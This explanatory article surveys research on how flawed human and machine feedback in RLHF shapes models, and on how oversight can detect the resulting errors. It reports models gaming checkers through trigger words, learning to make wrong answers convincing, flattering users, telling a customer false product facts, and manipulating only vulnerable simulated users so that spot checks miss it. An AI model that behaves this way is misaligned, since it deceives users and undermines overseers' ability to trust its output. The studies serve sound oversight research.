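Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Some models tolerate fewer errors, and one collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

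Errors that a system can trigger do much more harm. When a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, against 85.6% with a sound checker. In another study, a machine judge tended to approve answers that opened with stock phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up containing only the words "Thought Process:". A trigger does not always lead to collapse, however, and a version that worked only half the time added too little reward for the model to learn it.

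Gupta and Joshi also describe errors that belong to particular questions. A system cannot trigger these at will, so they reduce accuracy gradually or by a limited amount. The misconceptions in the running example are errors of this kind, and can lead the system to answer wrongly on at most the 20% of questions they affect. An evaluator's weakness for confident or flattering answers is more dangerous, since a system can sound confident on any question.

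For random errors, theory predicts that the speed of learning depends on how much more often the checker approves right answers than wrong ones. The system improves if this difference is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. In the running example, the difference is 33 points overall, which suggests slow but steady improvement, but it is −60 points on the misconceived questions, so training makes the system worse on those.

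### The best-known experiment with human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a system better at convincing people without making it more accurate. It used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

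The reading task used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's earlier judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

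| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate after training, but raters approved more of their answers. Wen and colleagues emphasise two increases in how often raters approved wrong answers: 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming. They counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. The increases cannot come from a shift towards questions that raters misunderstand, which produces the whole rise in the running example.

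The raters seemed to try at least as hard on the programs from after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Some of the trained model's arguments included invented statistics. Its programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the rater's, while the program from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first one.

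Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the earlier effect.

### What the re-examination found

In 2026 the conference that had published the study carried a re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the work, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to several problems in the code:

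- In the reading task, the reward models never saw the story. They saw only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but not for being right.
- The model in training saw only the beginning of each story. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check, it judged that between 86% and 89% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question.
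- In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read.

They reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the reward model based on Arena votes. With the original set-up, the reward again rose and accuracy again fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

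When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model and prompts explain part of the difference from the original result.

They did not repeat the human study. Their repaired training made the model more accurate, but 28% of its answers were still wrong, and raters might have found those more convincing than before. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, though they would be somewhat surprised if the bugs explained most of the effect there. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in a commercial product trained on its users' feedback. They object that the experiment reveals little about how strong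 the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

Wen and colleagues responded in the version posted on an online forum. They argued that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model because real raters do not have time to check every answer against a long document. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

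The argument about raters' time is partly right, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model in training. A model that cannot find the right answer can gain reward only by arguing better for a guess. So the reading experiments still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing when neither the model nor the reward model can tell what is right, but not that a model learns to mislead when it could have answered correctly.

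The programming result is the stronger remaining evidence, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and real people judged the programs. But it comes from only one experiment with ten raters, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The programming result and the comparison with training on true correctness together make some amplification likely, but the 18.3-point figure is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

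### Feedback from a camera and from users

The robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object is an older example of the same mechanism. A simple learning program had exploited the raters' difficulty in judging depth. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. But the developers could easily tell that the hand was empty once they looked for it, whereas a subtle mistake in a long report is hard to find even when someone is looking.

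The problem reached a commercial product in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become noticeably more eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

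The tests before release had similar blind spots. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and had no specific test for sycophancy. If developers use the same preferences to train a system and to decide whether it is ready, the evaluation is likely to miss the errors that training introduced. The episode can't show how much of the change came from the new reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

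Users may be worse than paid raters at noticing flattery, since they are judging replies to their own opinions. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulative tactics. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would therefore see mostly good behaviour.

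### When training increases flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a system more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Let p be the chance that the starting system agrees. Training changes this chance by

p · (1 − p) · (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where M₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over answers that agree, M₀ is the same average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. Under weak training, this means that agreeing answers score higher on average. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough, even if most score badly.

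In the running example, suppose the user shares the raters' misconception. The system initially agrees 30% of the time, and at λ = 1 we can set M₁ = 4 and M₀ = 1, so Z = 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9. The chance of agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 3 / 1.9, or 33 percentage points, to 63%. Accuracy therefore falls from 70% to 37%, as in the earlier calculation.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the answers that endorsed the mistake a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

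They then generated several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. With more answers to choose from, the reward model's flaws have more effect on which one is kept. If a system agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the best of four answers agrees 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time, and the best of 16 almost always does. As predicted, generating more answers led to more flattery on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less on the others.

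On most prompts, more optimisation made the answers more truthful. Whether a system becomes more sycophantic overall depends on how many prompts of each kind it receives and how strongly the reward favours truthful or sycophantic answers on each. In this test, a model fully trained with RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than the model before that training. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so it predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

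Shapira and colleagues also suggest that flattery will increase more when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person is likely to hold the mistaken belief in question. They have not tested this. If they are right, independent raters would limit the increase, but only when those raters do not share the user's mistaken belief.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

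A stronger test would change only what evaluators know during training. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator judged the assistant at the end of the conversation. In the alternative, a language model first simulated what happened after the customer's decision, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed, and the evaluator used this information to judge the assistant. In the main experiments, the same language model also played the customer and evaluator during training.

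When feedback was immediate, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the true value of customers' decisions fell below zero. One assistant falsely told a customer that two televisions had the required resolution. When feedback came after a simulated outcome, both satisfaction and true value rose.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use assistants trained in the two ways. A purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price.

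| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on feedback after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once people knew the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of people who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People who rated the assistants right after the conversation could hardly tell them apart, although one led to much worse decisions. This is better evidence of amplification than the reading task in Wen and colleagues' study, because the assistant here always had the correct information and could have answered honestly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a shopping task. After RLHF, over 80% of answers received the evaluator's top rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became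 more common.

The experiment used small models in a simple shopping task, with training feedback from an AI evaluator, so the size of the effect may differ for chatbots trained and used in other ways. The remedy also requires an accurate simulation of the outcome, which is easy when a list of product features determines that outcome but much harder for medical advice or a scientific theory.

### The errors that remain

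Even if training makes a system more accurate, it may make the remaining errors harder to find. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make this argument about AI agents that do AI safety research. Training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This happens whether or not the agents are trying to deceive anyone. Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation likewise requires no intent.

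The running example shows how large this effect could be. Raters reject 66.5% of the system's wrong answers before training but only 29.3% after training without a penalty, although the system gives almost the same number of wrong answers. If the developers relied on the reviewers' catch rate from the old system, they would greatly overestimate how many of the new system's errors reviewers will find.

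Training can make errors harder to find without making them more numerous. Where raters only guess, training does not push the system either way, and the errors that remain were there from the start. But training creates new errors when raters hold a misconception, and they will approve those errors. Bowkis and colleagues' argument requires only that the original errors remain, so it is fairly robust, but the amount of harm depends on how often training creates new ones.

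Bowkis and colleagues add that most sciences can recover from undetected errors because later experiments expose them, but in safety research a mistaken conclusion might lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. They support this with reasoning and examples, and have not measured whether training on approval makes research errors harder to catch. They suggest testing on tasks that only experts can judge, or on research problems whose solutions appeared after the AI system's training data cutoff.

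### An experiment that would measure the effect

Such tasks would also make it possible to measure amplification in ordinary RLHF. The experiment should start with a model that has all the information it needs and can already solve many of the problems. Researchers would train three copies of it in the same way, changing only the feedback:

1. The first copy learns from the judgements of non-experts with limited time.
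2. The second learns from correct judgements.
3. The third learns from correct judgements that the researchers have reversed at random, as often as the non-experts were wrong.

New non-experts would judge answers from all three copies without knowing which copy wrote them. If the first copy does worse than the third, the cause is the pattern of the raters' errors, not their number. In the running example, with enough data and strong training, the third copy would approach 100% accuracy, because labels reversed at random 33.5% of the time still favor the right answer on every question. The first copy would end at about 71%.

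The researchers would also compare how often raters approve wrong answers to the same questions, as Wen and colleagues did. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% with 90% probability takes about 515 wrong answers from each copy. Including an equal number of right answers would keep raters from rejecting everything. The total is 3,090 judgements, or about 155 hours at three minutes each, close to the 150 hours of human judging in Wen and colleagues' study. Repeating the measurement at several values of λ would show whether accuracy peaks and then falls while approval keeps rising, and so how much training a given group of raters can safely support.

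## Whether an evaluator's limits can be inferred from the evaluator's own judgements

A developer who knew which questions raters get wrong could ignore or reverse their votes on those questions before training amplified the errors. Developers have many votes but few known correct answers, so it would be useful to identify the raters' mistakes from the votes alone.

The running example shows why it is hard to infer evaluators' limits from their judgements. On a misconceived question, 80 out of 100 raters pick the wrong answer. They may want to pick the right answer but be mistaken about which one it is, or they may know the facts and prefer the other answer. Both explanations predict an 80 to 20 split, so by Bayes' rule the votes don't change the odds between them. A developer who initially thought a mistake was nine times as likely as a preference would still think so after a million votes.

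It is reasonable to assume that raters want the right answer to a factual question, but we cannot tell from this assumption alone which answer is right. An 80 to 20 split could come from a question that most raters understand or from one that most misunderstand.

### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which states what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. An explanation fits the observed behaviour π if

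p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

The table applies this idea to the running example. All four explanations predict the same votes. The last column shows what would happen if a system with perfect knowledge gave raters what each explanation implies they want.

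| Explanation | What raters want | How they vote | Right answers from the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | The right answer | For the right answer, except when they slip, guess or hold a misconception | 100% |
| Rational | Whatever most of them vote for | For what they want, with some noise | 65% |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | By habit | No guidance |
| Perverse | The wrong answer | Against their own wishes, except when they slip, guess or hold a misconception | 0% |

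Watching the same people in more situations does not remove this ambiguity, because a planner can fit their behaviour there too. Whatever the system does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function compatible with the people's behaviour.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that this does not help:

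1. Any explanation yields the behaviour once the program applies the planner to the reward function. A program for the behaviour therefore needs to be only slightly longer than the program for the simplest explanation.
2. A few more lines turn a program for the behaviour into a "rational" or "indifferent" explanation. These explanations are therefore always among the simplest.
3. A few extra lines also turn any explanation into its opposite, by reversing both the values and the planner. A sensible account of what people want is therefore about as simple as the claim that they want the reverse.

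A sensible account is probably longer than the "rational" and "indifferent" ones because it has to specify each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal because nobody has formally defined a sensible account. The three steps also assume an ordinary programming language, since a specially designed one could express the sensible account in a single character.

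People routinely infer each other's wishes and often agree about what those wishes are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others value and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone. A developer who wants to separate raters' values from their mistakes must also supply some assumptions.

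### The same ambiguity in preference comparisons

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, reaches a similar result for the comparisons used in RLHF. In this model, the log-odds that a rater picks answer A over answer B are

η + β · Δ

where Δ is how much better A is by the rater's own considered standards, β is how much attention the rater gives to that difference, and η is a default pull towards one answer, such as a liking for a familiar format. Votes reveal only the total.

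On a misconceived question in the running example, the log-odds of picking the right answer are ln(20/80), or −1.39. An attentive rater who values the wrong answer more and has no default pull would produce this figure (β = 1, η = 0, Δ = −1.39). So would an equally attentive rater who values the right answer 2 points more but has a default pull towards the wrong one (β = 1, η = −3.39, Δ = 2). On the guessed questions, an even split could mean that the answers are equally good or that raters missed a large difference. Xing calls the first case "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry formula treats both as close.

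Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about each pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers, C is the worst, and each pair gets 100 votes. A beats B in 55 votes and C in 55, while B beats C in 73 because C's faults are easy to see next to B. A has 110 wins and B has 118 (45 against A and 73 against C), so the fitted scores put B first.

Inconsistencies in votes like these are a warning sign. If scores explained the votes exactly, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C would equal those of A over C, but here the sum is 1.2 and the direct figure is 0.2. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes. The inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. They may come from uneven attention, but combining different voters and prompts can also produce them. The test would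 miss a bias that consistent scores can describe, such as a general preference for confident answers, because the Bradley–Terry formula fits that bias perfectly.

### How far modest assumptions go

Economists also try to infer preferences from choices and face the same ambiguity. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case where such inference worked well. A program learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and route quality improved by 16% to 24%. It helps that travellers learn from experience how long a route takes, whereas raters may never discover that an answer they approved was wrong.

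Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn people's biases if it started with some general assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person's behaviour is close to optimal or that the program knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

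Researchers simulated 12 kinds of people moving around a grid towards rewards. For example, some planned only a few steps ahead or underestimated the risk of slipping. A program inferred the rewards from their movements, and the researchers measured how much true reward it could collect by acting on what it had inferred.

| What the program assumed | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
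| People are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| People are rational apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Nothing about how rational people are, so it learned their planning from scratch | 2.6% |
| People are close to rational, with biases to learn | 86.4% |
| Biases are unknown, but the rewards are known in some tasks | 89.5% |

The third row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, and the last two show that fairly weak assumptions can largely overcome it. Shah and colleagues were more cautious, because their neural network only approximated planning. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planning program collected 98% of the reward, about ten percentage points more than the learned programs. But it averaged only 71.9% across all 12 kinds of people, because it did very badly with some who acted noisily. Learning the biases is therefore safer when the developer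 does not know what kind of person to expect.

For raters, the equivalent of tasks with known rewards is questions with known answers. The assumption that biases stay the same across tasks is harder to justify for raters, because their reliability varies with the subject.

The inference is harder when a person is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices eventually disappears. An observer can then infer the person's preferred action in each situation, but nothing general about how the person ranks the other actions.

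### When the model of the human is slightly wrong

Any practical model of a rater will contain some errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. A program that assumes the person saw both infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to them as the distant one.

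Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In the worst case they don't. For any set of observed actions, one can construct a person whose behaviour is almost identical to the model's but whose inferred reward is far from the true one. This person behaves oddly at exactly the actions in the data, so Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely. Under further conditions, they prove that

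average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

where D measures how far the person's behaviour departs from the model, and c measures how sharply the reward affects the probability of each action. Halving D then halves the bound. The main condition is, roughly, that making an option more valuable never makes a person who already prefers it switch to another.

They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity. As the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play towards the players' real behaviour, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew where the pad was. Their proof also assumes that the data would identify a single reward function if the model were right, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann dispute.

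Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between two reward functions. With c = 1 and D = 0.02, the bound above allows a typical error of 0.2. If the right answer deserves a score 0.1 higher than the wrong one, an error of that size could make its inferred score 0.1 lower instead, and a system trained on the inferred scores would prefer the wrong answer. By contrast, multiplying every score by 100 creates a huge distance without changing any preference.

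Their own measure is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. It suits training better, because the ranking determines which behaviour training favours. They find that, by this measure, very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. However, this result shows only that such errors are possible, and Hong and colleagues' game suggests that some ordinary human biases do much less damage.

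In the running example, the risk is greatest on questions where raters are close to chance. If raters are right 55% of the time on some kind of question but the developer's model estimates 45%, the developer will reverse the votes and turn the majority's right answers into wrong ones. If raters are right 20% of the time and the model estimates 30%, reversing the votes is still correct.

### What an evaluator's verdicts can show

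A rater who misses a distinction altogether presents a different problem from one who draws the wrong conclusion from it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, develops a theory of the first case. It sorts everything an evaluator might see into groups that the evaluator cannot tell apart, which together form the evaluator's partition. If P(s) is what the evaluator perceives when shown s, then

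if P(s) = P(s′), the verdict on s equals the verdict on s′

since the evaluator has nothing else on which to base a verdict.

Mahran's example is a judge who grades worked solutions by reading only the final answer. The reasoning in a solution is valid or flawed and the answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. The judge's partition has ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution with the same answer. When asked whether the reasoning is valid, the judge will be right about exactly one solution in each group, or 50% of the time, however carefully the judge reads the answers.

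Suppose the judge tests other systems, called examinees, by showing each one a solution and asking it to reproduce the solution. The judge accepts any reply that looks the same as the original, which here means any reply with the same final answer.

| What the examinee distinguishes | Result over all 20 solutions |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answers | Can pass every time |
| Answers only | Can pass every time |
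| Answers only, but it reads 8 as 3 | Fails at least once |
| Reasoning and answers, but it reads 8 as 3 | Fails at least once |

An examinee that reads 8 as 3 must give the same reply to two solutions that differ only in those digits, and that reply cannot match both final answers. Passing every time therefore proves that an examinee can tell all ten answers apart. The test sets a lower limit on what an examinee can distinguish but no upper limit, because the judge sees the same result whether or not the examinee also reads the reasoning. Failing does not show that an examinee is weaker overall, since the one in the last row notices flaws that the judge never sees.

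The theory also limits what evaluators can report about themselves. If a judge sees a valid and a flawed solution separately and cannot tell them apart, it will make the same comments on both, including any comment about confidence. Showing them side by side is a different test, and the judge may then notice the difference. Running the same judge again adds nothing, but with a second judge who reads only the reasoning, the two judges together could tell all 20 solutions apart.

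These results assume an idealised setting in which distinctions are perfectly sharp, the same input always gets the same reply, nobody remembers earlier questions, and the judge tests every case. Mahran shows that random replies weaken the floor only slightly. An examinee that cannot tell two solutions apart passes on both with probability at most 1/4, or at most 1/64 if the judge presents the pair three times.

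A greater limitation is that an evaluator can tell things apart without understanding them. A program that copies its input passes the judge's test but cannot solve anything. Similarly, the raters in the running example can distinguish the two answers to a misconceived question, but they consistently choose the wrong one. The theory therefore explains why verdicts cannot reveal what an evaluator fails to notice, but it does not cover misconceptions.

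### Outside information that can break the tie

A developer can distinguish a rater's mistakes from preferences by using information from outside the rater's ordinary judgements. Expert labels are the most direct source, and a few may be enough if each applies to many questions. With very many votes per question, the questions in the running example fall into three groups, with votes split 95 to 5, 50 to 50 and 80 to 20. An expert who checked ten questions from the last group would find the majority vote wrong on all ten. The developer could then reverse the votes on the whole group, which would raise the overall share of right answers from 65% to 85%. The ten checks would take less than an hour, at three to five minutes each.

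Real questions will seldom divide so neatly. If the majority were wrong on half of the questions with an 80 to 20 split because of a common misconception, and right on the other half, which were merely difficult, reversing the majority answer for the whole group would gain nothing. An expert would have to check each question or find another way to tell the two kinds apart.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a small set of trusted comparisons to find suspicious labels in a much larger set. The method estimates whether giving a training label more weight would make the reward model better or worse at predicting the trusted choices. The researchers tested it on 15,000 comparisons after reversing some labels to favour long or flattering answers. It detected the reversed labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier-detection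 methods did, using 2,629 trusted comparisons for length and only 171 for flattery. They then ran it on the original labels, and human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled. The researchers had to design each trusted set around a particular bias, so a developer needs some idea of which biases to look for.

Giving raters longer to study the same item can separate errors caused by haste from other errors. Suppose that with an hour per question, the raters in the running example would know the answers they now guess but keep their misconceptions. A single rater's accuracy would rise from 66.5% to 80%. Changed votes would show where raters had been guessing, but unchanged votes could reflect either knowledge or misconceptions. Studying 100 questions would take each rater 100 hours. Xing suggests recording how long raters take and where they look as a quicker clue, although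 these measures still need testing on judgements of AI answers.

Later outcomes can expose misconceptions that evaluators would still hold after further study. In the shopping experiment described earlier, people rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. But outcomes take time to arrive, and the developer may have replaced the system by then. When outcomes depend on many things, detecting the effect of advice also requires many cases. If 70% of patients recover after good advice and 60% after bad advice, a trial needs about 470 patients in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

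Finally, a developer can plant errors in answers and see whether the rater notices them. If a rater approves 40 of 50 answers with planted errors, the true approval rate for such answers is probably between 69% and 91%. The test takes only 50 judgements, plus the work of writing convincing errors, but the errors must resemble the ones that the AI system produces.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed a related method mathematically in *From Observation to Intervention*. A user repeatedly chooses among options and learns from whether each choice succeeds, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose one option succeeds 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The user then perceives a success rate of 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 70% of the time, so the observer cannot tell the two apart,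 however many choices it sees.

The observer can learn more by causing failures on purpose, though each one has a downside. After enough failures in a row, an unbiased user abandons the option, but a user with confirmation bias who is already confident in it dismisses the evidence and keeps choosing it. The method does not expose a user who recognises every failure but overlooks some successes, because planted failures never trigger that mistake. By the same reasoning, a developer should plant some unusually good answers as well as bad ones, to find out whether raters reject work they ought to approve.

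None of these sources of information is available for some questions, such as whether a proposed safety method will still work on AI systems much more capable than any that exist. Experts may share the raters' misconception, longer study may not change anyone's mind, the outcome may be decades away, and nobody can plant an error without knowing what would count as one. Wei Dai's question about how to set ε, the share of questions that people get wrong in Irving's debate protocol, is hardest to answer in such cases. A developer can test raters on similar questions with known answers, but has to assume that they make the same kinds of mistake on the questions nobody can check.

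## Whether help works where the evaluator knows least

A developer who cannot tell which votes are wrong can still try to help raters make fewer mistakes. Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether the help works, because raters can raise it just by copying a good AI system's answers. A better measure is how often raters are right when the AI system is wrong.

Suppose the raters in the running example consult an AI system that answers 80% of questions of each type correctly. They sometimes copy its answer and otherwise judge as before.

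| How often raters copy the AI system | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the AI system is right | Accuracy where the AI system is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Half of the time | 73.3% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Always | 80% | 100% | 0% |

The raters' average accuracy rises by 13.5 points even though they stop catching any of the system's errors. Training the system on the judgements in the last row would be useless, because raters who always agree with it reward its right and wrong answers equally.

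### Sandwiching

Help for evaluators is hard to test on questions that nobody can answer, because nobody can mark the results. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts work with the model to produce answers they can trust, and experts assess those answers only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors would then judge the advice. The non-experts face the same difficulty that developers expect to face with more capable systems, but here the experts can find their mistakes.

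In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version. They used multiple-choice questions, with existing answer keys in place of experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One task used MMLU exam questions. The other asked about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants couldn't read in full within the five-minute limit.

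| Who answered | MMLU | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model scored much higher than the model alone or than they did without help, but the results for each task came from only four people and samples of 100 questions. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which would be impossible on questions nobody can answer. The researchers also excluded one person from each task for scoring far better than the rest without help, since sandwiching requires people who know less than the model.

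Working with the model also made people overconfident. When the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the MMLU questions and 88% of the time on the reading questions.

### Answering what one knows and deferring otherwise

Bowman and colleagues thought participants succeeded partly because they questioned the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found reason to doubt this. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

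This strategy works well as long as people know things that the model does not. In the running example, raters who answered the half of the questions they knew raised the accuracy of a machine that was right 80% of the time by 7.5 percentage points. They would not improve the accuracy of a machine that is right 95% of the time. Raters who follow this strategy catch errors only on questions they could have answered without help. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors is likely to fall on questions these raters can't answer, and the raters would accept all of those errors.

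The reanalysis is suggestive, but people ask more about questions they find hard, so long conversations could be associated with wrong answers whatever strategy people used. It also doesn't explain the results of the reading task, where the length of the conversation made no measurable difference. Few people could have known those answers in advance, and participants reported asking the model for quotations and searching the story for them, so the gain on that task is better evidence that people were checking the model's work.

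### Hard questions in law, surgery and Lojban

To test whether help works when people know little about a subject, Recchia and colleagues wrote or adapted two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each while chatting with GPT-3.5. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand, and participants knew it was usually right. Half of them also read its arguments for both answers before chatting.

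The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly less often. Those who also read both arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not measurably different from the model's score.

These participants' average scores understate how well they judged the model's answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the work, mentions 72 cases in which a person answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, so they avoided its error 38% of the time. They also rejected about 18% of its right answers, which is why they scored below it. A person who always deferred to the model would have scored 75% and corrected nothing. The participants' judgements were less accurate than that person's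 would have been, but they would be more useful for training because they approved right answers more often than wrong ones (82% against 62%).

In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model itself supported the right answer during the chat, so the participants contributed little. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. This method would fail against a model whose false answers were consistent with one another.

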